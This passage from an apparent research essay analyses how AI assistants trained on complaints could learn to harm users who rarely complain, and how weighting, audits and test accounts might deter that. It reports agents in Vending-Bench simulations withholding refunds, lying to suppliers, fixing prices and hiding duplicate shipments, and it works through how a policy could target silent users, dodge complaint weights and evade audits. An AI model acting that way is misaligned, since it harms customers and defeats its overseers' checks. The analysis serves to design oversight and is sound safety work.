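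These customers weren't silent, since they had written to ask for their money, but the agent ignored them. The penalty for a complaint, *L* in the earlier formula, was close to zero, so a customer's readiness to complain made no difference and the agent had no reason to single anyone out. The simulations also didn't train the models on complaints. The refusals show that a model with a profit goal can treat refunds as a cost to avoid, but they aren't evidence of neglect or targeting.

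In its reasoning about the $3.50, Opus 4.6 compared what it would gain by not paying with the risk of a bad review. The same comparison decides whether harming a silent user raises the reward. The model worked out the answer during the task, so it didn't have to learn it by trial and error in training. An agent that could also see which customers had posted reviews before might work out whose refunds to skip. None of these examples includes an agent doing that, but it would be a way for an agent to target customers who rarely complain without any training on complaints.

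There are some signs that agents are more willing to do harm when it is hard to detect. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied to a supplier and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, but warns against reading too much into one test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from the suppliers who sent them. The victims here were suppliers, not customers who stayed silent.

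The models also often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model might be more careful with real people's money, or it might keep a habit that had worked in the simulation.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the opposite problem in a real shop, which an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Anthropic's account of customers who pressed the agent until it gave them discounts and free items. Like the clerk in the rug shop, it favoured people who asked. Colleagues who didn't ask presumably paid full price, which is at most a mild form of neglect, and the agent didn't need to know who they were.

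## Reweighting the complaints that arrive

If some users rarely complain, a company can give each of their complaints more weight. Inverse propensity weighting weights each complaint in proportion to one divided by the probability that its user complains when harmed. With the right weights, a policy receives the same average penalty for harming a user who rarely complains as for harming anyone else. But a company can't determine these probabilities from complaints alone, and weights that are right on average can still leave some users unprotected once a policy is trained on the weighted complaints.

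### Weights of 2 and 20

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 users, 900 complain about a harm half the time and the other 100 complain 5% of the time. The two groups' weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.05 = 20. If the service harms one in ten users in each group, it can expect 45 complaints from the larger group and 0.5 from the smaller group. Multiplying these by the weights gives 90 and 10, the true numbers of harmed users.

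The same calculation works for any mixture of users. A harmed user with propensity *c* complains with probability *c*, and her complaint counts as 1/*c*. She therefore adds *c* × 1/*c* = 1 to the total on average, and an unharmed user adds nothing.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) shows how to train a model on such data. Weighting usually needs labelled examples of both harmed and unharmed users, but complaints label only harmed ones. In the paper's version, a complaint from a silent user stands for 20 harmed users. The other 19 didn't complain and would otherwise be counted as unharmed, so the company subtracts 19 from that count. If 10 of 100 silent users are harmed, an average of 0.5 complain and 99.5 don't. Subtracting 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 from 99.5 leaves the correct 90 unharmed users. The paper proves that the resulting measure of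 a model's errors is right on average if the propensities are right.

The weights also correct the incentive. Suppose again that short-changing a user gains the policy 1 point and a complaint loses it 5. Without weights, the expected loss was 2.5 points for an ordinary user and 0.25 for a silent one, so harming silent users raised the reward. With weights of 2 for ordinary users and 20 for silent ones, the expected loss is 5 points in both cases (5 × 2 × 0.5 and 5 × 20 × 0.05). Fixing a mistake is now worth the same in both groups, which removes one cause of neglect.

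Any penalty above 1 would now be enough to protect the silent group. If the company lowered the penalty to 1.2, a complaint from an ordinary customer would subtract 2.4 points, whereas without weights every complaint had to subtract more than 20. The policy would then gain much less from giving ordinary customers refunds they aren't owed.

### Rare complaints with large weights

The weighted total is right only on average. If the service harms ten silent users, there is a 60% chance that none of them complains, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is at least 20, so it never equals ten. The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 14 when the true figure is 10, compared with about 9 for the other users, whose true figure is 90. If the service harmed all 100 silent users, there would be a 38% chance of six or more complaints, and the estimate would then be at least 120 victims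 in a group of 100.

More data reduces the noise, but slowly. To bring the typical error down to 10% of the true figure, the company would need 100 harmed users in the ordinary group and 1,900 in the silent one. At the example's rates, that means about 190,000 users.

Noise also affects training. Suppose the program updates the policy after every 1,000 conversations, and the assistant misleads ten silent users in each batch. In 60% of batches, these answers would gain ten points and incur no penalty. In the rest, they would produce a net loss of at least 90 points. Honesty scores better on average, but most updates would reward the assistant for misleading silent users. Training methods often limit how far one conversation can change the model, which would weaken the rare, large penalties that protect these users.

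False complaints are another problem. If 1% of unharmed users ask for refunds they aren't owed, the estimate for the ordinary group rises from 90 to about 106. For the silent group it rises from 10 to 28, because each false complaint counts 20 times. Bekker and colleagues assume that every label is correct, which here would mean that nobody complains without cause.

The company also has to know the propensities. The table shows what happens if it uses the wrong one for the silent group, whose true propensity is 5%:

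| Assumed propensity | Weight | Estimated harmed users (true figure 10) | Expected penalty for harming a silent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the true propensity to complain is 5%, assuming 1% multiplies the estimate by five, while assuming 10% halves it. *PUe* (2026) warns that errors can cause large bias when the assumed propensity is close to zero, as it is for silent users.

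Deterring harm requires much less accurate estimates of the propensity to complain than counting harm does. The policy benefits from harming a silent user only if the company assumes a propensity above 25%, five times the true value. A company could therefore cap its weights at, say, 10 to reduce noise. It would undercount harmed silent users by half but still deter the policy from harming them.

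No weight can help users who never complain. One divided by zero is undefined, and there would be no complaints to multiply anyway.

### One complaint rate, two explanations

Complaints alone can't separate the harm rate from the complaint propensity. Ten complaints from 1,000 users could mean that the service harmed 2% of users and half of those complained, or that it harmed 20% and only 5% of those complained. The correct weight for each complaint is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the weighted estimate is either 20 harmed users or 200.

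Dividing users into smaller groups leaves the same problem within each group. Bekker and colleagues point out that if any user can have any propensity to complain, a low propensity can't be distinguished from a low chance of harm. They therefore assume that the propensity depends on fewer characteristics than the harm does. In a shop, for example, the propensity might depend only on a customer's tone, while the chance of a wrong answer also depends on the product and the question.

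Even then, estimating the propensity within each group requires a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list several that would work. One of the easier ones to apply is that the company can identify a set of cases that are all positive. For example, billing records might show that the shop charged 400 customers twice. If 20 of them complained, the propensity for double charges is 5%, and the second explanation is correct for that kind of harm. It may still be wrong for bad advice about a warranty.

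### Weights from lists of victims

Raval applied this approach to the victim lists and complaints from his nine law-enforcement cases. He calculated each zip code's weight by dividing its predicted ratio of victims to complaints by the ratio for the median zip code, so a complaint from the median zip code has a weight of 1.

Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19, so the correction is small for much of the country. The median weight for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97, and 90% of them have weights between 1.45 and 2.54. In Los Angeles, complaints from Malibu and Santa Monica have weights below 1, while those from South Central and East LA have weights above 2.

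These modest weights change the picture considerably. In 2015, areas where almost everyone was Black made 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per head than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their estimated fraud rate was about 3.5 times that of areas with no Black residents. (The estimate was about 2.6 times in Raval's 2019 analysis.) Almost entirely Hispanic areas made about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their weighted rate was 10% higher.

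Raval's weights are relative, so they show which areas' complaints deserve more attention but not how many victims each complaint represents. A company would need that number to set a penalty. Complaints per victim varied by a factor of about 400 across his cases, so the average for one kind of fraud is a poor estimate for another.

The weights also describe areas rather than individuals, so someone in Malibu who never complains gets a low weight because her neighbours complain readily. In the running example, the silent group needs ten times the weight of the other users. If the company only doubled it, from 2 to 4, the expected penalty for harming a silent user would equal the 1-point gain.

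Raval suggests that online retailers could apply the method, since they have addresses for their customers and for those who complain. That works directly only when every customer is a victim, as he could assume in his cases. Otherwise the retailer first has to find out whom it harmed. He also proposes outreach to persuade more victims that complaining is worthwhile, which would reduce the need for large weights and the noise they cause.

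### Weights from repeated reports

Liu and colleagues measured reporting rates for fallen trees and similar problems by counting repeated reports of the same problem. The measured rate depends on the observation period. If researchers always stopped counting just before the second report, they would find no repeat reports anywhere, however readily people reported problems.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which struck New York around midday on 4 August 2020, so they knew roughly when the trees had come down. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better at estimating a group's average delay than the delay of a single report, and weighting requires only the group averages.

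The city could use these estimates to correct for late reports. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. If similar reports arrive from both boroughs on the same day, the tree in Queens has probably been dangerous for longer, and inspectors could visit it first.

A customer is usually the only witness to her conversation with a shop's assistant, but the assistant may make the same mistake with many customers. Suppose it gives 300 people the wrong deadline for returning a product. Once one of them complains and staff confirm the error, the shop can search its records for the others. If half of the curt customers complained but only 5% of the apologetic ones did, those rates are the two groups' propensities to complain. The shop should leave the first complaint out of the calculation, because it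 would not have searched its records without that complaint.

This method finds only mistakes that at least one customer noticed and reported. It misses the most convincing false answers, so it will overestimate propensities for harms that are hard to notice.

### Assumptions about who clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan sort conversations by topic and estimate three unknowns for each topic: the share of good answers, the chance that a user clicks after a good answer, and the chance that she clicks after a bad one. The record contains only two numbers, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so they also rely on general knowledge of how people use feedback buttons.

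For example, suppose 4% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 6% get a thumbs-down. Perhaps 80% of the answers were good, and users rate 5% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Or perhaps only 40% were good, and users rate 10% of both. Both explanations produce the same ratings.

To choose between such explanations, Morandi and Viswanathan add priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before looking at the data. They assume that users click after roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to click after a bad one, allowing a wide range around both values. They make no specific assumption about how good the answers are.

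They tested it on a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. By those scores, 62.5% of the answers were good. The researchers hid the scores, simulated users' clicks and tried to recover the 62.5%. Users' readiness to click varied by topic, and dissatisfied users were more likely to click, by a factor that also varied by topic up to a set maximum. The table gives the errors in percentage points:

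| Maximum factor for dissatisfied users | Raw average of clicks | Weighting by topic | Method with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 43 points for the raw average, but these detailed results start at 2.5. The priors made the estimate worse when dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than others, but helped a great deal in the other three cases. The four versions of the model without these priors missed by 22 to 33 points at a maximum factor of 10.

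Weighting by topic is a form of inverse propensity weighting, but it divides by the share of all conversations in a topic that get a click. It corrects for people clicking less often in some topics, but not for dissatisfied people clicking more often than others within a topic.

The simplest model predicted the number of clicks almost as well as the model with priors, but its estimate of true quality was off by 26 points. Since very different explanations fit the same clicks, a company can't choose between them by testing how well they predict new clicks.

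The simulation also favoured the priors. It drew each topic's basic click rate evenly from 2% to 12%, a range that averages 7%, the figure the researchers had assumed. The test also ignored about half of the conversations, which the sorting step had discarded because they didn't belong to a clear topic. In 50 repeats, the method's 95% range always contained the true quality, but it was typically about 40 points wide, so a company couldn't use it to tell whether a new version of its assistant was slightly better than the old one.

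Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies estimate the priors from the feedback dashboard by assuming, for this step only, that about half of the answers are good. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up, the chance of a thumbs-up after a good answer is then about 10%. They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are loose enough to allow for other levels of quality. But if a company treated these values as exact and applied them to the same totals, the estimate would always be 50%, whatever the dashboard showed. The approach is more convincing for tracking changes in quality after a one-time calibration, provided people's clicking habits stay the same.

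The method also assumes that, within a topic, users who got equally good answers are equally likely to click. Silent users break this assumption. If a policy harmed all 100 silent users and nobody else, the service could expect five complaints. Dividing by the average propensity of 45.5% would give an estimate of about 11 harmed users.

### Estimating both factors at once

Wang and colleagues try to learn the propensities from the feedback itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on signals such as whether a user copied a reply. It treats the signal as a product:

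copied = liked × acted

Each factor is either 1 or 0, so a user copies a reply only if she likes it and is able to act. If no copy is recorded, she may have liked the reply but been unable to act, been able to act but disliked the reply, or both disliked it and been unable to act. For complaints, the corresponding factors are harm and complaint propensity.

ImplicitRM has two estimators, one for the chance *p* that the user liked the reply and one for the chance *t* that she acts. If she copied it, she must have liked it. If she didn't, the chance that she liked it anyway is

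*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

In the running example, with harm in place of liking, harm occurred in 5.3% of the cases where an ordinary user's record is blank and 9.5% of the cases where a silent user's is. Training calculates these probabilities from the current estimates of *p* and *t*, adjusts both estimators to fit them, and repeats. The final estimator of *p* serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues compared it with 15 other methods on three public datasets. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect):

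| Dataset | Blanks count as dislikes | Inverse propensity weighting | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The weighting in this comparison also treated blanks as dislikes, which helps explain why it had so little effect. Bekker and colleagues' version avoids this by subtracting the hidden positives from the blanks.

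Better reward models also produced safer chatbots. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, a chatbot trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93, compared with 0.84 for one trained with the simplest reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances for the blank records are already correct. But those chances depend on *p* and *t*, the two quantities the method is meant to estimate. The data contain only the product *pt*, and many pairs of values give the same product. Both estimators have the same design and take the same summary of the conversation as input, so nothing explicit in the method makes one of them represent preference and the other action.

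Assumptions about the shape of the two factors can help. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proved that the data can determine both factors if they follow logistic curves (a particular S-shape) with different parameters. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) adds that the two factors may still be interchangeable under such assumptions, so one has to know which curve belongs to which factor. ImplicitRM uses flexible neural networks, which don't impose such a shape.

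ImplicitRM's good results may instead come from the way the simulation was designed. Wang and colleagues started from datasets with known preferences and hid some of the positive ones at random. Every liked reply had the same chance of being recorded, regardless of the user or topic, so the test included no equivalent of a silent user. It shows that ImplicitRM can recover preferences from incomplete feedback, but not that it can distinguish people who rarely complain from people who are rarely harmed.

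### Showing the same answer to different people

Search engines face a similar problem. Researchers often model the chance of a click as the chance that a result is relevant multiplied by the chance that the user looks at it.

*Identifiability Matters* (2023) examines when clicks can be used to estimate separately the chance that people see a result and the chance that they click it once they see it. If one result always appears first and another always appears fifth, the first may get more clicks because it is better or because people see it sooner.

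*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies models that predict clicks using one network for relevance and another for position. It proves that the two effects can be separated using the data if the same or similar results appear in different positions. Even then, the clicks reveal only relative differences between positions, because adding a constant to one network's output and subtracting it from the other's leaves the predictions unchanged.

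A shop could try something similar by estimating harm from the question and answer alone, and the propensity to complain from the customer's characteristics alone. If curt customers complain ten times as often as apologetic ones after receiving the same wrong answer, their propensity is ten times as high. The shop still wouldn't know whether the propensities were 50% and 5% or 10% and 1%.

Targeting would remove the overlap this comparison needs. If the assistant gives misleading answers only to apologetic customers, there are no curt customers who received the same answers. Hager and colleagues found a related problem in search, where the system that ranked the results can amplify a model's errors about users' behaviour, particularly if those errors are related to where results appear. They propose reweighting the data to reduce this effect, but a shop can't reweight answers that it never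 gave to one of the groups.

### When a policy trains against the weights

Suppose a company has correctly estimated that its silent group of 100 people complains about 5% of harms on average. In fact, 50 of them complain about 10% of harms and the other 50 never complain. Before training, the service harms five people in each half, so the company can expect 0.5 complaints. Weighting complaints by 20, the inverse of 5%, gives the correct expected total of ten harms.

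However, reweighting can reward the policy for harming users in the second half. With a penalty of 5, the policy loses an average of 5 × 20 × 0.1 = 10 points for harming someone in the first half, but nothing for harming someone in the second. A policy that can recognise users in the second half gains 50 points by harming all of them and treating everyone else well. The weighted estimate of harm across the whole service then falls from 100 users to zero, although the service is still harming 50.

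In general, harming a user brings an expected net gain if her own propensity to complain is less than *b*/*L* times the average used to set her weight, where *b* is the gain from the harm and *L* is the penalty before weighting. In the example, that means less than a fifth of the average, so people in the ordinary group who complain less than 10% of the time would be at risk too. Raising *L* protects more of them but leads to more unearned refunds, and it never protects people who don't complain at all.

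The weights still make targeting harder. Without them, a cue had to be more than 18 times as common among silent users as among the others. With them, it has to pick out the 50 people who never complain. Even if it flags nobody from the other half of the silent group, it must be more than 72 times as common among those 50 as among ordinary users, and many real cues would fall short of that.

A policy could get around the weights without recognising people by causing a different kind of harm. Suppose the company calculated its weight of 2 from missing parcels, which ordinary customers complain about half the time. If they complain about misleading warranty answers only 5% of the time, the policy gains 1 point from each such answer and loses an average of 5 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.5 points. Misleading ordinary customers about warranties then raises its score, even though the weight is correct for parcels.

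Finer weights, based on a separate propensity for each kind of customer and harm, would close some of these gaps. But the company would have fewer complaints from which to estimate each propensity, and the policy may still respond to differences that the company hasn't measured. Individual weights would also require scoring how likely each customer is to complain. The company would have to keep that score from the assistant, because it would be an ideal cue for targeting customers who rarely complain.

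### When training changes the propensities

Training can also make the weights outdated. In the earlier example based on Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators, training made errors harder to spot and cut the complaint propensity from 29.5% to about 17.5%. A company still using the old weight would count only 59% of the harmed users, so harm would appear to have fallen by 41% even if the number of harmed users had stayed the same.

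The expected penalty would fall by the same proportion, from 5 points to about 3. That is still enough to deter the harm in this example, but the policy now gains whenever people notice even less. Weighting corrects for differences in complaint propensity that the company has already measured, but it doesn't stop training from rewarding answers that make people even less likely to complain.

Morandi and Viswanathan expect their priors to carry over to new versions of a model as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this, because people who have been misled more convincingly are less likely to click thumbs-down, even with the same buttons.

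A company could measure the propensities again after every update. But Raval's victim lists came from completed court cases, while the coding assistant that Jackson and colleagues describe can get a new version every five hours. At that rate, the weights would usually be based on how people reacted to an earlier version.

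## Audits and other checks that do not wait for complaints

Weighting complaints can't protect users who never make any, but an audit can, because the company chooses which conversations to check. In a random audit, staff take a random sample of conversations, whether or not the customer complained, and compare the assistant's answers with the facts. If the sample included the conversation with the woman who bought the lamp, they would find two charges in the payment records and a reply that calls one of them a temporary hold.

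The company sets each user's chance of being audited, so it knows that chance exactly and can keep it above zero for everyone. It can't do either with a user's chance of complaining. Survey researchers faced a similar problem with people who were out when the interviewer called. Houseman, in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem*, describes a 1949 plan in which interviewers called once and asked whoever answered whether they had been at home at five other times. The researchers gave more weight to people who were often out, but the plan still missed anyone who was never at home. More generally, Houseman thought survey researchers had "too much confidence that weighting poor data will give good results".

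### Following up a sample of silent users

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a two-stage design for postal surveys. Researchers post a questionnaire to everyone in a sample and, after the deadline, interview in person a random subsample of those who didn't reply. If they interview one non-respondent in ten, each interview counts as ten people when the answers are combined. Singh, Kumar and Manoj K. (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, note that the combined estimate is unbiased. This holds however much respondents and non-respondents differ, provided everyone in the subsample gives an interview.

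A company can use the same method, with complaints in place of the posted replies and audits in place of the interviews. If the earlier service had ten times as many users, it would have 1,000 silent users, who complain about 5% of harms, and 9,000 others, who complain about half. It harms one in ten of each group, 1,000 people in all, and can expect 455 complaints. Of the 9,545 users who don't complain, 545 have been harmed. If staff audit one in ten of these users, they should find about 54 or 55 harms. Multiplying that number by ten and adding the complaints gives an estimate of about 1,000 harms, without any guess about how readily users complain.

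The company can also use the audits to estimate the propensities needed for weighting. Among the 1,000 silent users, it would estimate about 100 harms and receive about five complaints, which gives a propensity of 5%. The audit estimate of 100 harms would have a typical error of about 28. An estimate from weighted complaints would have a typical error of about 44, even if the company knew the right weight.

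Interviewers need people to cooperate, but auditors can usually work from records. They would need to ask customers only about harm that records don't show, such as whether someone acted on bad advice. Silent customers might ignore these questions too, but following up can work. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* describes a survey in two American states, where only 27% of people in one state and 39% in the other replied at first. A random sample of 1,300 non-respondents then received a shorter questionnaire with a financial incentive, and more than 90% of them answered. Even customers who answer can't report harm they haven't noticed.

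### How many audits remove the incentive

In the running example, the policy gains 1 point by harming a silent user and loses an average of 0.25 points to complaints, for a net gain of 0.75 points. Suppose the company also audits a random share of conversations and deducts a penalty for each harm the auditors find. If the auditors catch every harm in the conversations they check, the policy no longer gains from harming silent users once the audit rate multiplied by the penalty is at least 0.75. A penalty of 5 points would require auditing 15% of conversations, and a penalty of 50 would require auditing 1.5%. To protect users who never complain, the rates would have to be 20% and 2%.

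Auditors can check whether the shop owed a refund, so audit penalties needn't encourage unearned refunds as heavy penalties for complaints do. When auditors make this check, a correct refusal brings the policy no audit penalty, however angry the customer is.

Rare audits with large penalties take less work than frequent audits with small ones, but they give training a noisier signal, just as large weights on rare complaints do. If the assistant misleads ten silent users in each batch of 1,000 conversations, auditors who check 15% of conversations will miss all ten in about 20% of batches, while auditors who check 1.5% will miss all ten in about 86%.

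Auditors also overlook harms in conversations they do check. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, training cut the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught from 59% to 35%. The table shows the audit rates needed to protect users who complain about 5% of harms:

| Share of harms that auditors catch | Audit rate with a penalty of 5 | Audit rate with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 1.5% |
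| 59% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 35% | 43% | 4.3% |
| 10% | Impossible | 15% |

A company that chose its audit rate when auditors caught 59% of harms would therefore be auditing too little once they caught only 35%. Auditors with payment records should catch a much higher share of double charges. Auditors who are not doctors or lawyers may be little better than the customer at spotting bad medical or legal advice. If auditors never recognise a certain harm, no audit rate will deter it.

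### How many checks reveal targeting

A company may need few checks to discover that something is wrong. Suppose 2% of conversations involve users whom the policy targets, and the policy harms them every time. A random check then has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.98ⁿ. For 149 checks, that is just under 5%, so the company has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The number of checks needed is practically the same for a service with a hundred thousand conversations as for one with a hundred million.

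If the policy harms these users only a tenth of the time, harm occurs in 0.2% of conversations and the company needs about 1,500 checks. If auditors also miss half the harmful conversations they check, it needs about 3,000.

An audit can find a harmed customer without revealing that the policy targets people like her. Suppose the assistant harms targeted users 10% of the time and others 1% of the time. A sample of 1,500 conversations would include about 30 with targeted users, three of them harmful, and about 15 harmful conversations with others. If the company already suspected this group, three harms in 30 conversations would be strong evidence, because a 1% harm rate would produce that many in only about one sample in 300. But if the company compared 300 possible groups of this size, it would expect about one to have three or more harms by chance.

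### Checking likely silent users more often

A company can save work by auditing some users more often than others. In the running example, ordinary users complain enough to protect themselves. If the company could identify the silent users, it could audit 15% of their conversations and almost none of anyone else's. For every 1,000 users with one conversation each, that would take about 15 audits, instead of the 150 needed to audit all users at the same rate.

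The same approach helps find rare harms. Suppose a company flags a tenth of its conversations as likely to involve silent users, and these include 80% of the conversations with targeted users. If the policy causes harm in a tenth of its conversations with targeted users, checking 186 flagged conversations would give a 95% chance of finding a case, compared with about 1,500 checks of conversations drawn from everyone. But if the company checked only flagged conversations, the policy could cause harm in the other 20% of conversations with targeted users without being caught. So every conversation still needs some chance of being checked.

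In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, US Census Bureau statisticians Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) examined a similar choice for the 2017 Economic Census, a survey of businesses. They compared following up the same share of non-respondents in every industry with following up a larger share where few businesses had replied. Equal shares are simpler and should add the least random error, but they may leave too few businesses from industries with low response rates. Unequal shares can fix this but add more random error. In the shop, if staff audited 15% of flagged conversations and 1% of the rest, each harm found would count as about seven in the first group and 100 in the second. Finding one more or one fewer harm among the unflagged conversations would therefore change the estimate considerably.

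Concentrated auditing also reduces privacy. The company has to predict who rarely complains, perhaps from customers' language or past behaviour, and its staff then read those people's conversations most often. At an audit rate of 15%, someone who has ten conversations a year has an 80% chance that a stranger reads at least one of them. That may be acceptable for questions about a lamp, but it is much harder to justify when people discuss their health or marriage. It would help if a language model read the conversations first, though it might miss the same harms that customers do.

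### Test accounts

Staff can pose as customers to check the assistant without reading private conversations. They can invent a double charge, ask about it and compare the reply with the answer they know to be correct. They can also use a test account to check a rare situation as often as the company likes.

Test accounts may miss a problem because they lack the cue that triggers it. Suppose the policy misleads only customers who use a certain apologetic phrase, which 20% of silent users and 1% of others write. Staff who write in their own style could open a thousand accounts and never use it. If they instead copied the wording of randomly chosen customers, they wouldn't need to know which phrase mattered. About 3% of their messages would contain it, and about 100 messages would give a 95% chance of including it at least once.

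Copying a customer's wording doesn't help if the assistant is responding to her history. A new account has no record of five earlier mistakes that she didn't complain about, and an invented record may not resemble a real one. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditing finished conversations avoids both problems, because the assistant has already answered a real customer before anyone selects the conversation for an audit.

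### Groups that stand out in reports

Complaints can help direct audits, even if they can't replace them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for finding groups that a system harms unusually often. The test flags a group when its share of the reports exceeds its share of the system's users by more than a chosen factor.

In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler for each group repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. If the group isn't over-represented by more than the chosen factor, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 290 is at most one in 290. If the test raises an alarm whenever a gambler reaches that multiple, the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups is at most 10%, however long the test runs. The company can therefore look at the results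 after every report.

To separate harm from readiness to report, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. Reports from people who suffered no harm count too. For any group:

share of reports / share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is a group's harm rate divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is its report-to-incidence ratio divided by the overall ratio. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and the company is confident that the group's relative reporting is at most 1.25, it can infer that the group's harm rate is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

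Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With an alarm factor of 2, the betting version identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later research confirmed that young men had the highest risk. But the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, and the database includes reports that doctors and manufacturers are required to make, whereas nobody is required to report problems on behalf of a shop's customers.

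For mortgages, Dai and colleagues used real American loan decisions from 2019 and simulated the reports. They counted it as a harm when a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to income. Reports came only from rejected applicants, and the researchers varied which of them reported most. They ran the test 100 times for each pattern, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages for the betting version:

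| Rejected applicants who report most | Reports before an alarm, factor of 1.2 | Harm rate of the flagged group, relative to average | Reports before an alarm, factor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| All report equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Those with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

The test found groups with a high actual harm rate even when most reports came from people whom the lender had good reason to refuse. A faster but less reliable version did worse in one such case, where the groups it flagged had an average harm rate only 5% above normal. In all the simulations, applicants' readiness to report depended only on their finances, not on who they were, so the results don't show how well the test would work when some users don't report harm.

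The formula shows how it could fail. If the service in the running example harmed all 100 of its silent users and 90 of the other 900, both groups would complain at the same rate, even though the service harmed the silent users ten times as often. A low reporting rate makes an alarm more convincing, but we can learn little about a quiet group from the absence of one.

Random audits would fix this. If auditors caught the same share of harms in both groups, silent users would account for 100 of every 190 harms found, or 53%. A company could run the same test on these harms instead of on complaints.

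One advantage of reports over audits is that users notice problems nobody had thought to check for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, who exposed the problem by posting its strangest replies online. The paper points out that problems are more likely to get attention on social media if they affect many people and make entertaining posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, and no comparable public response followed. The delusions were also harder to fix than the update, which OpenAI could withdraw.

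### Making it easier to complain

A company might hope to need fewer audits if it made complaining easier. The FTC provided a test of this on 22 October 2020, when it replaced its fraud-reporting website overnight. The new site cut the process from seven steps to two, let people tell their story near the start and stressed that a report could protect others. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the change, adjusting for existing trends and the day of the week.

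Online complaints jumped by 28%. The number of visitors didn't rise detectably, but the share who finished a complaint rose by about seven percentage points. Complaints by phone and to the BBB and CFPB showed no clear change, so the new online complaints don't seem to have come from those channels. An earlier draft, Grosz and Raval's *Hassle Costs and Consumers’ Voice* (2023), put the increase at 40% because it used a more flexible curve for the trend on each side of the change. With a straight line, the draft also reported 28%.

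Grosz and Raval estimated complainants' race from their names. Complaints rose by 31% among white people, 34% among Asian people, 27% among Black people and 24% among Latinos. When the estimates also used location, the increases for Black and Latino people fell to 20% and 22%. The increase was similar for people under 40 and over 60. These results fit Raval's earlier view that difficulty in complaining isn't the main reason victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas complain less.

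Some signs suggest that the site reached people who rarely complain. Complaints became 36% shorter and easier to read, which might mean that less educated people had begun to finish them, or only that the new form had already asked for some of the details. Raval's weights, which are higher for places where fraud victims rarely complain, rose by an average of 9%. But more people gave their zip code on the new site, so part of that rise could come from people who would have complained anyway without saying where they lived.

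Complaints about telemarketing (66%) and impostors (53%) increased the most. Most people who encounter these scams lose nothing, so the redesign brought in many reports of attempted fraud, which are useful to investigators. Even so, the share of complainants who reported losing money didn't fall detectably.

A 28% increase is far too small to remove the incentive to harm silent users. It would raise a complaint propensity of 5% to 6.4%. In the running example, the expected penalty would rise from 0.25 points to 0.32, while the policy gains 1 point from the harm. Lew's *User Interaction with Digital Platforms* cites 1,400 complaints compared with two million victims. A 28% increase would raise the number of complaints to about 1,800.

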